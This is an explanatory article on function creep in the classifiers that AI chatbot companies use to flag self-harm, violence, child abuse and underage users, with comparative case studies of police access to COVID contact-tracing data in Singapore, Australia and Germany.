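# Function creep in classifiers that monitor AI conversations for user safety

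## How chatbot companies scan conversations for danger

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, scan users' conversations for signs of danger. The dangers include suicide and self-harm, planned violence, child sexual abuse, and use by people under 18 of services meant for adults. The main tool is the conversation-monitoring classifier, a program that scores a message or a whole conversation for signs of a defined danger. When the score passes a set level, the system creates a record called a flag, and an employee may then read the conversation and decide what to do.

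The scanning produces sensitive records, such as a note that one user seemed suicidal, that another seemed violent, or that a third is probably fifteen. Police, advertisers and lawyers could all find uses for these records. Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a data system's use beyond its original purpose. Whether chatbot monitoring is prone to it depends partly on what the programs detect, how often they are wrong and what the companies keep.

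OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to the Khaleej Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company now monitors for self-harm too.

### From a message to a decision

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes that a former boss leaves the office by the back door at six and will soon be sorry. The user may be planning an attack, drafting a thriller or venting. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes what the company's systems and staff do with such a message.

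Companies first scan conversations with software. OpenAI has listed classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its tools, which it applies to users' behavior as well as their words. Engineers train an ordinary classifier on large numbers of labeled examples until it can score new text for, say, violent intent. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, can do the job from written instructions. OpenAI first built this approach for its own use, then released a model called gpt-oss-safeguard to developers. The model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning, as Help Net Security explained in *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The approach suits harms that are new or changing, or that have too few examples to train on, in settings where speed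 matters less. It also makes it easy to add a target category, meaning a kind of content or conduct that the system looks for, because the operator can rewrite the policy without changing the model.

Hash matching works on files, so it would not flag the message about the boss. A program computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI said its list comes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. This method misses images that nobody has cataloged, so OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier on uploads, and in November 2026 it announced a further detection tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A blocklist is a simpler tool, a list of forbidden items such as words or web addresses that a program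 checks for matches. Reports from users and outside bodies can also alert a company to a problem, as OpenAI noted in *Transparency & content moderation*.

If one of these tools flags the message, trained staff assess it in context. OpenAI said that they consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time, because an automated system may pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. A reviewer might scroll up and find three chapters of a thriller. The company said that reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. (This safety review is separate from the reading of chats to improve OpenAI's models, which Cox described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026).)

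The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If a user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It can also use milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access, and considers past violations when it chooses among them. Users can appeal. In Britain, OpenAI aims to finish reviews of reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, according to its *The UK Online Safety Act*.

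Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioral experts on the difficult ones. The company can then make a referral, which is a report about a user that it sends to police on its own initiative. Anthropic also makes referrals, as Wilkins reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

Stricter rules apply to child abuse material. US law requires companies to report apparent cases. OpenAI said that it reports every instance, including requests for such material, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for these reports. OpenAI also bans the account immediately.

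### Helplines, alerts and age estimates

Most of what the safety systems do doesn't involve the police. The most common response to a user in distress is probably to give them the number of a crisis line. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to an international directory elsewhere. The model does this without anyone at the company having to read the conversation first. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to automatically end chats with users who fixate on violence, and that repeated endings might lead to a temporary account pause, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

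A detection can also lead the company to alert a third person. A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts, and safety alerts are then on by default. When the software detects a serious self-harm concern, a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI notifies the parent by text message, email or push notification. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent learns what kind of concern came up and where to find help, but cannot read the conversation. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI expanded the alerts in July 2026 to tell parents when it had closed a teenager's account over violence.

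OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. If the software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation. Reviewers then aim to check the case in under an hour. Any notice to the contact gives the general reason but doesn't include a transcript.

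Age prediction works on the account as a whole. OpenAI's model estimates whether the account holder is under 18 from the age of the account, the hours when the person is active, patterns of use and the age the person gave. It may also use the general topics of the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the model estimates that the holder is under 18, OpenAI automatically moves the account to a restricted version, which it launched in August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens and which has no ads.

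OpenAI's age prediction will wrongly classify some adults as under 18. OpenAI invites them to prove their age to Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate, which OpenAI stores. Correcting the error therefore creates a new, more exact record of the user's age, although OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account once the user has verified. OpenAI is also extending age prediction to a second safety use. Bot Mutiny reported that the company is working to restrict answers that could help someone commit violence whenever it predicts that a user is under 18, even if the user's chats show no violent intent.

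### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier's score is a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold it must reach before anything happens. A false positive is a flag on a person who presents no danger, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. When the danger is rare, even a good classifier can have very low precision.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags when very few users are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. The classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 1,080 true flags and about 1.2 million false ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 972 planners and about 12,000 harmless people flagged.

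The company could raise the threshold. Suppose the stricter setting catches only half of the planners but wrongly flags just one in 100,000 of the others, and the reviewers perform as before.

| Invented example, one week | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose threshold, software alone | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| Loose threshold, after review | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
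| Strict threshold, software alone | 600 | 12,000 | 4.8% |
| Strict threshold, after review | 540 | 120 | 82% |

The strict setting misses 660 planners, compared with 228 under the loose one, so it is not as much better as it looks. Its figures also overstate the reviewers' accuracy, since the harmless conversations it flags are likely to be the most alarming and the hardest to dismiss.

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only displays a helpline number, a false positive takes up a second of the thriller writer's time, and a company can sensibly accept a thousand needless messages for each one that reaches somebody in trouble. If a flag sends police to the door, the loose threshold would mean about twelve visits to harmless people for every planner, even after human review. Such a visit can frighten people, leave them with a police record and occasionally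 get someone hurt.

A flag made for one response keeps its error rate when someone reuses it for another. A detective who treated the 1.2 million loose flags as a list of dangerous people would be wrong about more than 99.9% of them. Sorting flags by score helps somewhat, but only by showing reviewers where to begin. Google's Content Safety API, for instance, gives images and videos higher priority for human review the more likely they are to be abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

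A loose threshold also creates a lot of reading for reviewers. At two minutes a flag, the example's 1.2 million flags would take about 1,000 people a full working week to read. The Pulitzer Center's summary of *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with millions of messages. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or let flags wait.

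None of these figures estimates the accuracy of a real system. OpenAI said it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the example's 12,972 reviewed cases a week, so its process either flags far fewer cases or discards far more. Bot Mutiny pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no breakdown of the referrals and no count of adults misclassified as teenagers. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has promised to publish a first Community Safety Report in 2027.

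### What each step leaves behind

A conversation flagged by mistake can leave much the same records as one flagged correctly. OpenAI's April account did not list these records, but most can be inferred from the steps it described. The last column below gives plausible interests, not requests that anyone is known to have made.

| Step | Record | Who could want it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Score for each danger | Engineers tuning the system; plaintiffs trying to show that the company had a warning |
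| Flag | Label giving the type of danger | Police looking for suspects; regulators checking enforcement |
| Flag | Excerpt or full conversation | Police and prosecutors; either side in a lawsuit; developers seeking training data |
| Human review | Reviewer's note and decision | A user who appeals; the family of a victim; regulators |
| Enforcement | Account history, with warnings, bans and linked accounts | Police; other companies that want to exclude the same person |
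| Age prediction | Predicted or verified age | Advertisers; regulators enforcing child-safety rules |

OpenAI has also added safety summaries, records that carry safety-related context over from earlier chats. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small factual error does little harm while the summary only makes ChatGPT more careful, but it could do more harm if a lawyer or detective later read the summary as a description of the user.

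Outsiders can obtain such records without the company's consent, which lawyers call compelled access. A warrant is a judge's order that allows police to search for or seize specified material, in the United States on a showing of probable cause. Prosecutors and lawyers in civil cases can often issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant records to the other. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act provides for binding orders from national authorities, including orders to supply information. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received no orders under that law in 2025, though OpenAI publishes its figures on government requests for user data separately.

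All of these demands apply only to data that still exists, so it matters how long, and in what form, a company keeps conversations, scores and flags. OpenAI promises in its privacy policy to remove deleted data within 30 days, with exceptions for security, safety and legal reasons, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. Courts can also issue a preservation order, which forces a company to keep data it would otherwise delete.

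According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted Claude conversation from its storage within 30 days, but if its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If Anthropic keeps both for the maximum time, it will spend five years holding a score that marks a conversation as dangerous without the text needed to check that score.

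OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for some business customers in which OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer holds the text or the only keys to it. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review and reporting.

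## What counts as function creep

Defining function creep as "use beyond the original purpose" is too broad, because most long-lived systems acquire uses that their designers did not plan. A more exact definition would distinguish uses of a self-harm flag that change what the monitoring system is for from those that could have been part of it from the start.

Hundreds of publications a year criticize some technology for function creep, usually without defining the term. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops wrote the first paper about the concept itself, *The concept of function creep* (2021). On Koops's definition, a data-processing system undergoes function creep when its "proper activity" changes in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable."

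### The parts of the definition

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is usually less than it can do. The page *function creep*, from a digital ethics course in Utrecht, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but is meant for hitting nails. The purpose of a data system is harder to determine. A chatbot company may describe its monitoring differently in a privacy policy and a blog post, and its users may expect something narrower than either.

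A transformative change is a change in kind. If a company starts scanning Portuguese as well as English, its system does more of the same. If it sells the flags to a life insurer, the system becomes a tool for setting premiums. The change can also come in small steps. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. An employer might go on to use it to track attendance, or to detect whether workers are wearing face masks. Each step looks like a modest extension, but a system for controlling access has become one for supervising workers. Koops argued that the accusation of function creep draws attention to changes that look linear but are not.

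In the definition, "imperceptibly" modifies "transformative," so people may see every step and still miss that the system has become something else. The change doesn't have to be secret, although the word "creep" suggests slowness and stealth, as Koops noted. Koops wrote that function creep causes concern partly because the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative and therefore requiring discussion." A company could announce each new use in a blog post, and the change could still fit the definition if the company presented every use as a routine update. The Utrecht page adds that people may get used to a gradual change that they would have rejected at launch.

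A change is contestable when people could reasonably dispute whether the new activity belongs to the system. "Therewith" in the definition means that the change is open to dispute because it altered the system's character and nobody properly discussed it. The dispute may still end with everyone accepting the new use.

Koops treats the term "function creep" as a criticism that invites debate. It implies that something has gone wrong, and the people who run the system should then respond. In a passage that Kornweitz quotes, Koops asks them to explain why the change fits "what the system is supposed to do" and, if necessary, to make it more acceptable. A company could answer the criticism by showing that the new use fits the old purpose, or it might keep the new use but limit it, for example by asking users to opt in.

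Koops relates function creep to several older ideas, some of which help explain how it happens. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a company with a good distress classifier may start looking for problems it could solve. Another idea is the ratchet effect, in which a step is easy to take but hard to reverse. Once parents rely on safety alerts, for instance, a company would struggle to withdraw them. Koops also links function creep to slippery-slope arguments, which hold that one step makes the next more likely.

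### Neighboring terms

Feature creep is the accumulation of features in a product. A chatbot that gains a voice, a shopping assistant and a calendar has undergone feature creep even if the company does nothing new with anyone's data. Writers don't always distinguish feature creep from function creep. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* reports that some used "function creep" for the stealthy addition of app features and others used it as a synonym for mission creep.

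Mission creep is the expansion of a project beyond its original aim. Journalists began using the phrase in 1993 to describe the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Somalia. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the phrase especially for measures that outlast the crisis they were meant for. A safety team that starts by monitoring for suicide risk and later adds gambling and political extremism is an example of mission creep. If a colleague in another department passes the team's old suicide flags to an insurer, the flags have a new function, although the team's mission is the same.

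Surveillance creep occurs when monitoring spreads to more people, places or behavior. It often accompanies function creep, but either can occur alone. For example, a company could stop scanning conversations and later use the flags it already holds for a new purpose.

A data breach, in which someone obtains or exposes data without authorization, isn't function creep because it doesn't change what the system is supposed to do. A thief who publishes a list of suicidal users may still do more harm than any advertiser would with the same list. Function creep usually involves people who have legitimate access to the data.

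Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) distinguishes two further kinds of change. An affordance is something a technology makes possible. It can change when, for example, better software infers a diagnosis from an old conversation that earlier software could only label as sad. A safeguard rollback removes a protection, such as a rule that two reviewers must agree before the company contacts police. Either change can make a system more intrusive while its official purpose stays the same.

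An openly legislated new use is the hardest of these to separate from function creep. American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases that began as healthcare tools for prescribers. State laws then explicitly opened them to law enforcement, and in many places they are now used for criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* calls this function creep. The case fits Koops's definition well if legislators passed each law as a small technical extension. If they openly debated turning a medical record into a police record, the change was not imperceptible, though patients may still object to it.

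Lawmakers sometimes leave a record of the original limits. Verfassungsblog quotes a committee that considered it "hardly thinkable" to extend the surveillance powers in a terrorism law, with their comparatively vague justifications, to serious crime in general. After that statement, it would be hard to present such an extension as routine.

### Five questions about a change

Koops's definition calls for a judgment about a change as a whole. It helps to establish first what has changed, which five narrower questions can do:

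- Is there a new purpose? A company that scans for self-harm in order to offer help might use the flags to study which chatbot personality keeps lonely people talking longest.
- Is there a new recipient? The flag might go to a parent, a police force, an employer or another department of the same company.
- Is there a new target category? A system that looks for suicidal statements might start looking for eating disorders or drug use.
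- Is there a new population? OpenAI's alerts to third parties cover teenagers with linked accounts and adults who name a trusted contact. Sending them about adults who never signed up would add a population.
- Is there a new consequence for the person flagged? A flag that used to bring up a helpline number might now close the account.

A target category can grow without anyone adding a new name to the list. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains a similar process that the psychologist Nick Haslam described as concept creep, in which ideas about harm expand horizontally to new kinds of thing and vertically to milder cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include adults at work and online intimidation, as well as single or unintentional acts. "Self-harm" could expand in the same way, horizontally to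 extreme dieting and vertically to gloomy jokes about Monday mornings. The classifier would then flag many more people under the same label.

The questions also help identify changes that involve no new data. OpenAI's plan to restrict answers about violence for every user it predicts to be under 18 uses the same prediction about the same people, still for safety, but adds a new consequence. The new consequence matters because a threshold that suits one response may work poorly for another, as the false-positive arithmetic showed.

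The answers to these five questions can suggest whether a change is function creep, but they don't settle it, even when all five are "no." *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues that some changes to a system's data or algorithm should count as repurposing even when its task stays the same. Suppose a self-harm classifier that used to read single messages starts reading three years of a user's chats. All five answers might be "no," but many users would be surprised by the change.

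### One flag, six uses

Suppose a company tells users that it scans chats for self-harm so it can offer help. A 16-year-old writes that nobody would notice if she disappeared, and the classifier flags the message. The table compares six possible uses of the flag with the company's stated purpose. It leaves out target category and population because the system has already flagged this user for self-harm.

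| Use of the flag | New purpose? | New recipient? | New consequence? | Function creep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a helpline message | No | No | No | No |
| Trains a better self-harm classifier | Arguable | Perhaps, if new staff label it | No | Probably not |
| Goes to a parent | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the family agreed to |
| Goes to police under a published policy | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy's date and wording |
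| Suppresses an ad | Arguable | Yes, the ad system | Yes, a mild one | Open to dispute |
| Comes out in a lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not from a single disclosure |

Showing the girl a helpline message is clearly part of the classifier's original function, so it isn't function creep. This is true even if she was quoting a song, because flagging her by mistake doesn't give the classifier a new function.

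Using a message to train a better self-harm classifier is close to the original purpose, and most people would probably accept it. They could still object that the company is keeping a painful message for longer and showing it to more staff, and that the benefit goes to future users. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* proposes assessing such changes against users' reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the data, and messages about suicide are among the most sensitive kinds of data. Using the message to train a model that predicts which users will cancel their subscriptions would be a much clearer case of function creep. The same paper treats a switch to predicting something different as an easy case of repurposing.

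If the girl and her mother linked their accounts knowing that serious flags would produce an alert, the alert is part of the system's proper activity. If the company later switched alerts on for all teenagers through a quiet settings change, there would be a reasonable argument that this was function creep. The company could say that a parent is the obvious source of help for a 16-year-old. A critic could reply that for some teenagers the parent is the problem, and that a girl who expected a helpline number didn't expect the system to alert her mother.

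Whether the police referral counts as function creep depends largely on when the company announced the policy. If the company said plainly, before it began scanning, that staff might contact police, then referral was part of the system from the start and is not function creep, however bad someone may think the policy is. If the policy came after the scanning began, publishing it does not settle the question. A line on the ninth page of a privacy policy gives notice that data may go to police, but few users would learn from it that a system that offered them help could now also report them to police.

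What the police do also matters. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* describes function creep as often moving from a context of care to one of control. An officer who checks that the girl is alive is arguably still providing care. If a detective reads the same chat and opens a drug case against her, the flag is being used for control.

Suppressing the ad may be harmless. Few people would want the company to show her an ad for sleeping pills that night, and a defender could call the suppression a safety measure. But it requires the company to connect its advertising system to a signal about her mental health. The company could later use the same connection to choose ads for her, which would be a plain case of function creep if done without open discussion. Reasonable people could disagree about whether function creep begins with the connection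 or only with that later use.

In the lawsuit, a court requires the company to hand over the flag. The purpose and the recipients are both new, but any business record can end up in court, and one disclosure hardly changes what the monitoring system does. It would be function creep if the company began designing its flags with future trials in mind, or if lawyers came to treat chatbot flags as a standard source of evidence about people's states of mind, because the system would then arguably have a second function.

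### The objection that reuse can be good

Many new uses of old data are beneficial. Driver's licenses began as a traffic safety measure and gradually became a general form of identification. The article on African phone data counts the use of phone records for public health, which is its own subject, as function creep. Kornweitz cites a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues repurposed a medical risk-scoring system to test it for racial bias. The system used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick.

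If uses like these are good, calling them "creep" seems to beg the question, since the word implies that a change is bad before anyone has shown that it does harm. Koops answers that function creep, unlike innovation, goes unacknowledged. A new use is innovation if its makers openly present it as new and others can discuss it. Obermeyer's team published its work in the journal *Science*, so the study is hard to call function creep on Koops's definition, although Kornweitz calls it that. A good use that was introduced unnoticed does qualify and so needs to be discussed, but it should hold up in that discussion.

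That answers the complaint about the word, but it is a weaker answer to Kornweitz's larger objection that repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work and that dominant interests decide what counts as the purpose. A chatbot company could state its purpose as "safety," which is broad enough to cover helplines, police referrals, age checks and much else, and then deny that any of them was a change. Koops's definition can't prevent this if the company alone decides what is proper. Two checks from outside the company help, though both require judgment. One is what users could reasonably have expected, and the other is whether people would have accepted the new use at launch. The Utrecht page recommends assessing the risks of each new function as thoroughly as those of the original system, ideally with an independent evaluation.

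Critics can also apply the term too early. The pandemic review found 30 authors who warned of function or mission creep, but their discussions were largely speculative and drew on earlier episodes such as surveillance after the September 11 attacks. A possible use of a system is a risk, and it becomes function creep only when the system's activity changes.

Kornweitz disagrees, arguing that a possible new use can do harm even if it never happens. The UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate, although the programme said Palantir had no access to the aid database. Similarly, a chatbot user could stop confiding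 in the software for fear that the company would send the police, even if it never would. The monitoring would then have harmed the user, even though nobody had yet used a flag for a new purpose.

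## Police use of contact-tracing data

To trace infections during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked people to let an app record whom they met or which places they visited. Several governments promised to use the records for nothing else. Police in Singapore, Australia and Germany then sought them for criminal investigations. The apps had the same health purpose but different laws and technical designs, so comparing them is useful for studying what keeps safety data away from the police.

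Some contact-tracing apps, called proximity apps, used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to log nearby phones. Others, called check-in apps, recorded that someone had entered a restaurant or shop, usually when the person scanned a QR code at the door. Detectives looking for witnesses will often prefer check-in records because they can ask for everyone who checked in at the scene.

### TraceTogether

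Singapore launched TraceTogether, a proximity app, in March 2020. Each phone kept an encrypted record of the other users it had been near and deleted entries after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the record went to the health ministry, whose staff used it to find that person's contacts. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the program, described these arrangements to Parliament on June 5, 2020, and said the data "is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, 2020).

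TraceTogether kept contact records on users' phones, but only the government could match them to names. Its server held each user's phone number and national identity number. Balakrishnan explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021) that when someone left the program, the government deleted these details, and other phones' records of that person could no longer be decrypted.

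On January 4, 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including this data. Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) presented this as an ordinary power. The next day Balakrishnan explained that police could order a person to hand over a phone, or the small token that Singapore gave to people without one. He said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021), "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

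Nobody had changed the app or the law between June and January. The police already had this power when Balakrishnan made the promise, so the promise was wrong from the start. TraceTogether is therefore an awkward case of function creep. The public understood the app to be for contact tracing, but the general law allowed a second use that nobody had announced. The public learned of that use before it became routine.

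The government admitted its error within days, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the website of MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy. Parliament passed an urgent law on February 2. It limited police use to seven categories of serious offense:

- offenses involving explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
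- terrorism
- killing, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug crimes that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody where the person is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

These limits override any other written law, and an official who misuses the data faces up to two years in prison, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The government would have to return to Parliament to add a category, as Sim reported in *Coronavirus*.

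Some members asked to add molestation and crimes against vulnerable people to the list of offences for which police could use the data. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but refused because they were less serious than the seven categories already listed. Under the internal controls described in Tan's speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), an officer of at least inspector rank had to make the request, and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. In her speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition member Sylvia Lim said that whether a riot qualified would depend on how badly somebody was hurt, and argued that the investigator alone should not decide.

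Police had by then made one request, in connection with a murder in May 2020. They got no useful data because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Another member had asked when police first accessed the data, but Tan gave only the month of the murder, so it remains unclear whether police made the request before Balakrishnan's June promise. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that police had made no further request.

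The law narrowed a police power that had covered every crime, but it is unclear whether it has blocked any requests for the data. Police had requested the data only for a murder investigation, which the new law would also have allowed, and no public record describes a request refused because of the law.

Singapore closed the system in early 2024 and deleted the personal data, except for the TraceTogether data from the murder case, which had not helped the investigation. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), police will keep that data indefinitely because someone could challenge the conviction or sentence many years later, and police might then have to disclose it.

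### Check-in apps in Australia

Western Australia launched a check-in app called SafeWA on November 25, 2020. The state government said it would use the records only for contact tracing and keep them for 28 days. On December 5, checking in became compulsory at many venues, with penalties of up to a year in prison or a A$50,000 fine. A week later, someone shot and killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth motorsport venue. Police obtained an order for SafeWA data two days after the shooting and received details of 1,639 check-ins, as legal scholars Morris and Bunn recount in *When Trust Fails Purpose* (2023).

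Police applied for SafeWA data seven times by the end of May 2021, and the health department released it three times, covering more than 2,400 people. One of the investigations concerned an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Justices of the peace had issued orders in six of the seven cases, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, so requiring outside approval did not limit police to serious crimes.

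SafeWA's privacy policy allowed disclosure to law enforcement, but when the government announced the app, it said the data would be used only for contact tracing. Morris and Bunn conclude that police access went against government policy but was lawful.

The state's auditor general learned of the access in March 2021, during an audit that had begun as routine. That month, the head of the health department warned the police that the access could damage public confidence. The state government also asked police to stop, and they declined, as iTnews reported in *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. The police commissioner, Chris Dawson, was also the state's emergency coordinator and had issued the directions that made checking in compulsory.

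The public found out in June, and Parliament passed a ban within three days. The Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* (2021) prevails over the state's criminal investigation law and makes the records inadmissible in nearly all court cases. Its definition of "use" includes seizing information and requiring someone to produce it, so the ban covers the method police had used. The maximum penalty for an individual is three years in prison. The ban applied retroactively to data collected since December 5, 2020, but police could go on using records they had already received under an order for the original investigation, so they kept the Motorplex check-ins.

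Queensland police used a warrant to get data from the state's Check In Qld app after a police gun and taser disappeared from a hotel. They wanted to identify a group of people who had reportedly behaved suspiciously. Officers later found the gun in a more thorough search of the hotel, according to the technology news site InnovationAus. The force then restricted such warrant applications to "extraordinary circumstances" and required a deputy commissioner's approval. The state government said it was considering a law, but until one passed, the police could relax the restriction themselves.

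Victoria's health department refused to hand over check-in data to the state police, the federal police and Illion, a credit-checking company. A department spokesperson said it had given no such data to law enforcement or private companies, according to iTnews' *AFP, Vic Police and Illion requested Victorian QR code data*. The refusal stopped an attempted reuse of the data, but it was a fragile safeguard because police could still have obtained the data with a court warrant.

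Australia's federal government had taken more care with COVIDSafe, the national proximity app it launched in April 2020. From the start, a legal order limited the data to contact tracing and overrode other Australian laws. Police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the rules protecting it. In May, Parliament replaced the order with a dedicated statute that carried penalties of up to five years in prison (Sarcevic, *Legislation passed to protect COVIDSafe app data*, 2020). Officials could see a user's records only if the user tested positive and agreed to upload them.

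Western Australia already had the federal ban as an example when it launched SafeWA seven months later. When it eventually passed its own ban, it did so quickly, which suggests that it could have done so at the start. It is unclear whether police ever tried to obtain COVIDSafe data, so the federal statute is better evidence that a government can write a strong ban early than that such a ban will hold when police seek the data.

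### The Luca case in Germany

German police obtained data from Luca, a privately developed check-in app that most of the country's states had adopted. The app recorded each guest's name, address, telephone number and length of stay. Since November 2020, the federal Infection Protection Act had banned the use of such records for anything other than contact tracing.

In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Investigators asked the local health office for the restaurant's records from the Luca contact-tracing app. The health office requested them from the app's operator, received data on 21 people and passed it on. Police then questioned the guests. The state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz) called this unlawful in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) and opened proceedings.

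Luca's maker said it routinely rejected requests from authorities for its data, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). The investigators instead went through the health office, the one body that was supposed to have access. The office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to release the records (Murphy, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). This made the request look like contact tracing, so the operator's practice of refusing authorities offered little protection.

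Prosecutors apologized, and the authorities involved conceded that the use had been unlawful. In March 2022, however, the state's justice minister reported that the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the file and decided that the access was lawful. The minister offered to explain the reasoning only in a closed session, because the investigation was still open.

The same office reviewed several cases in which investigators had used paper contact lists. It approved the use in two attempted manslaughter cases and a suspected gang theft, after weighing the seriousness of the crimes against the guests' interest in privacy. It rejected the use in a fourth case, in which police had used a male guest's contact form to identify him after he sexually insulted a waitress. Prosecutors had already dropped that case because they considered the data unusable, according to Ministerium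 der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022).

The commissioner read the statute as a flat ban, while the chief prosecutor's office weighed it against the seriousness of the crime. Under the prosecutors' reading, the German rule is somewhat like Singapore's law, except that prosecutors rather than legislators decide which crimes are serious enough. The justice minister added that the courts would ultimately decide and that the federal legislature could amend the provision.

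### A design without a contact list

All of these systems gave some authority the means to learn who had met whom or who had been where. Apple and Google released a system for proximity apps in 2020 that avoided this. Suppose Ana and Ben, who don't know each other, sit close together on a train:

1. Each phone creates a new random key every day and stores it.
2. The phone uses the key to generate short codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth. The code changes every 10 to 20 minutes, so a stranger can't easily follow Ana by listening for the same one.
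3. Ben's phone hears Ana's codes and stores them for about two weeks. It stores no name or location with them.
4. Ana tests positive and agrees to warn others. Her phone uploads its own recent daily keys to a server, but not the codes it has heard from other people.
5. Ben's phone downloads the keys of all users who have reported an infection. It regenerates their codes, finds that some match codes it heard on the train, and warns Ben.

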